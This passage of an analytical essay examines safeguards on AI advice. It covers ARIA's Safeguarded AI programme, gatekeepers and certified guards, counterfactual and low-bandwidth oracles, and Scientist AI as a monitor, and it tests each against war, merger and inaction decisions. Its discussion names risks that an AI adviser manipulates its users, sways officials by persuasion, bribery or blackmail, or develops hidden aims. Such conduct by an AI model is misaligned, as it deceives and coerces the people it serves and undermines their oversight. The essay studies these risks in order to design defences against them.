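The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

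ARIA has largely given up on the second aim. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan from May 2026, its new director, Ammann, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a related reason. The agency had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but the pace of progress proved it wrong. This matters particularly for advice because a gatekeeper can inspect only what passes through it, and an official with an openly available model on a laptop can ask it anything without going through the gatekeeper.

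The programme also cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the programme's leaders said they would probably have chosen none of the teams that applied, because ordinary AI progress was likely to supply many of the same abilities soon. ARIA later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems.

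Most of the new work is in cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple, who founded the programme, is now its technical adviser. The programme ends in late 2027.

This change is sensible because attackers are already using AI to find flaws in software, and a proof can rule out whole classes of flaw. But it mostly strengthens protection where proofs were already strong. In the calculation, it makes the 90% figure closer to true but doesn't reduce the 60 units that come through advice.

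Ammann's plan still includes some advice, in the form of "certified decision-support", meaning planning tools whose recommendations come with checkable guarantees relative to a formal model. Possible uses include balancing an electricity grid, managing supplies and designing clinical trials. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. A certified planning tool could prove that a delivery plan never leaves a hospital without insulin, if lorries and factories behave as the model assumes.

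Ammann suggests that for harder subjects, such as epidemics and the economy, the goal may have to be consistency rather than correctness, although consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

Some of the plan's other methods depend on having a safe alternative. A certified control system might have a main controller, a monitor and a simpler backup controller that takes over when something goes wrong. This suits an electricity grid, which operators know how to run cautiously. A foreign minister facing troops on the border has no equivalent safe option, because waiting may be as dangerous as acting.

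As AI systems write more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still review. The programme is therefore funding ways to show reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions. It also aims to give people affected by a specification a say in which risks are acceptable. Another worry is whether buyers can be sure that a proof describes the system they bought.

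### Wars, mergers and decisions to do nothing

To declare war, a president may need only a speech, a signature or a vote in the legislature. The orders then go to people who already have weapons and permission to use them. Nobody has to write a new program or build a new machine, so a checker has nothing to inspect.

Better guards on those weapons would still be worth having. Tegmark and Omohundro note that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros. But a guard against unauthorised launches would not stop an order from a president who has followed bad advice, because that order is authorised.

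Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this problem. They expect AI systems to be able to sway people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and warn that giving a small group too much power makes its members targets. They propose building precise conditions into the hardware, so that a missile might require signatures from five officials instead of one. This would help against bribery, but five officials who consult the same model could all receive the same bad advice.

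A stricter condition, such as "launch only in self-defence", would be harder to get around if a machine could test it. But whether an attack is self-defence can depend on what the other government intends, and no sensor can measure that.

Guards could also limit how a war is fought. A guard that blocks a drone from striking any location on a list of hospitals will protect patients whatever the minister has decided. But if a country starts an avoidable war and all 1,000 of its strikes obey the rules, the guards will have prevented none of the harm caused by starting it.

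Company mergers have the same difficulty. The directors vote, the shareholders approve and lawyers file the documents. The software that transfers the shares might come with a proof that every shareholder receives the right number, but if an AI memo exaggerated the savings, the merged company could still close factories and fail. A competition authority may block the deal, but it has to use its own judgement and may also be reading AI memos.

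A decision to do nothing is even harder to guard. If a minister rejects mediation, or decides not to evacuate a town, there is no action to block. A rule could require the minister to act in certain circumstances, but someone would have to describe those circumstances precisely in advance.

The share of harmful advice that must pass through guarded artifacts depends on the subject, so a single figure is misleading. The share may be close to 100% for advice on making a virus and close to zero for advice on whether to declare war. The 50% in the calculation averages very different cases, and a government that mostly worries about war should use a lower figure.

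Tegmark and Omohundro come close to conceding this at the end of their paper. They write that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government, and they list governance that provably meets its requirements as an unsolved problem. A company could pursue such capture partly through advice, without breaking any rules built into hardware.

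### Is an AI safe if it only answers questions?

Another way to reduce the harm is to change the AI adviser itself. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act, but could still be dangerous.

Isolating the oracle does little to help if its aims conflict with its users', because its answers can change what people do. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) adds that, even with good intentions, an oracle that gives a defending country enough information to sabotage its attacker has in effect helped one side attack the other. Somebody therefore has to decide which side it should favour.

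Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs that remove the incentive to manipulate people. In the "counterfactual oracle", the system earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the foreign ministry asks how many of the neighbour's troops will be at the border next month:

1. Usually, the system shuts down with no reward, and the minister then reads the answer.
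2. Occasionally, perhaps one time in 100, the ministry hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits a month, compares the answer with the true number and rewards the system for accuracy.

The system earns no reward when the minister reads its forecast, so it gains nothing by frightening the minister. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 fictional companies whose profits respond to predictions. When people see a forecast, a company makes 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 7.8. An oracle rewarded for being right after publication could forecast 10.5, and the company would then make exactly 10.5. The counterfactual oracle gets no reward for doing this, so it forecasts 6, even though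 that forecast is wrong once published.

That is often what people want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a prediction of danger should ideally turn out false because somebody acted on it. The paper proposes a version in which the hidden answers occur only in the system's internal planning, so the ministry would not have to discard any real answers.

The original design is less useful for choosing between options. It can be used to predict whether an ultimatum would work only if the ministry sometimes sends one after hiding the oracle's answer, which is hardly more practical than choosing policies by lottery. The ministry must also avoid asking a second oracle when it hides the first one's answer, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which the minister acts on the second one's advice.

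Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", must choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. The minister might allow only "talks", "sanctions" or "ultimatum". It is hard to manipulate anyone with one word, but "ultimatum" could still lead to war. Short answers can also be dangerous in combination. Two oracles that each choose from 32 messages can produce 1,024 different pairs, and people may not have checked them all.

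The worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where giving an answer can make it true. For example, if the oracle answers yes to "Will the neighbour attack this month?", the minister may mobilise the army, and the mobilisation may provoke the neighbour to attack.

Both designs address manipulation more than ordinary error, since an honest oracle can still misjudge a foreign government. But they could reduce the harm from advice without a guard on every later action. If restrictions like these removed a third of the 60 units of harm from advice, and proofs removed 36 units from artifacts as before, total harm would fall by 56%.

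### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of a safe adviser further by proposing a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, the system could make forecasts for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. A second copy could withhold forecasts that would improperly affect events such as elections.

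They argue that more computing power would bring the system's answers closer to the correct probabilities, and so make it safer. This relies on training the system towards a goal with a single best solution, and on no hidden aims emerging during training. Even then, a correct probability depends on the data, and more computing power would not reveal something a foreign president has told nobody.

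Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. Their concern is misuse, such as building a weapon, but a minister who consults an AI adviser every morning during a crisis follows much the same routine. The minister's ability to refuse at any step is an important protection, but if the minister almost always agrees, the adviser has most of an agent's influence without taking any action itself.

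Scientist AI could also act as a guard, by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action will do harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. A ministry could apply the same test to recommendations before they reached the minister. Suppose it blocked anything with more than a 1% chance of leading to war. In the border crisis, the estimates might be 2% for talks, 3% for sanctions, 5% for doing nothing and 10% for an ultimatum. The guard would block every option, including doing nothing, so the ministry would have to compare the estimates instead. That might well improve the decision, but no checker could confirm that the 2% estimate for talks was right.
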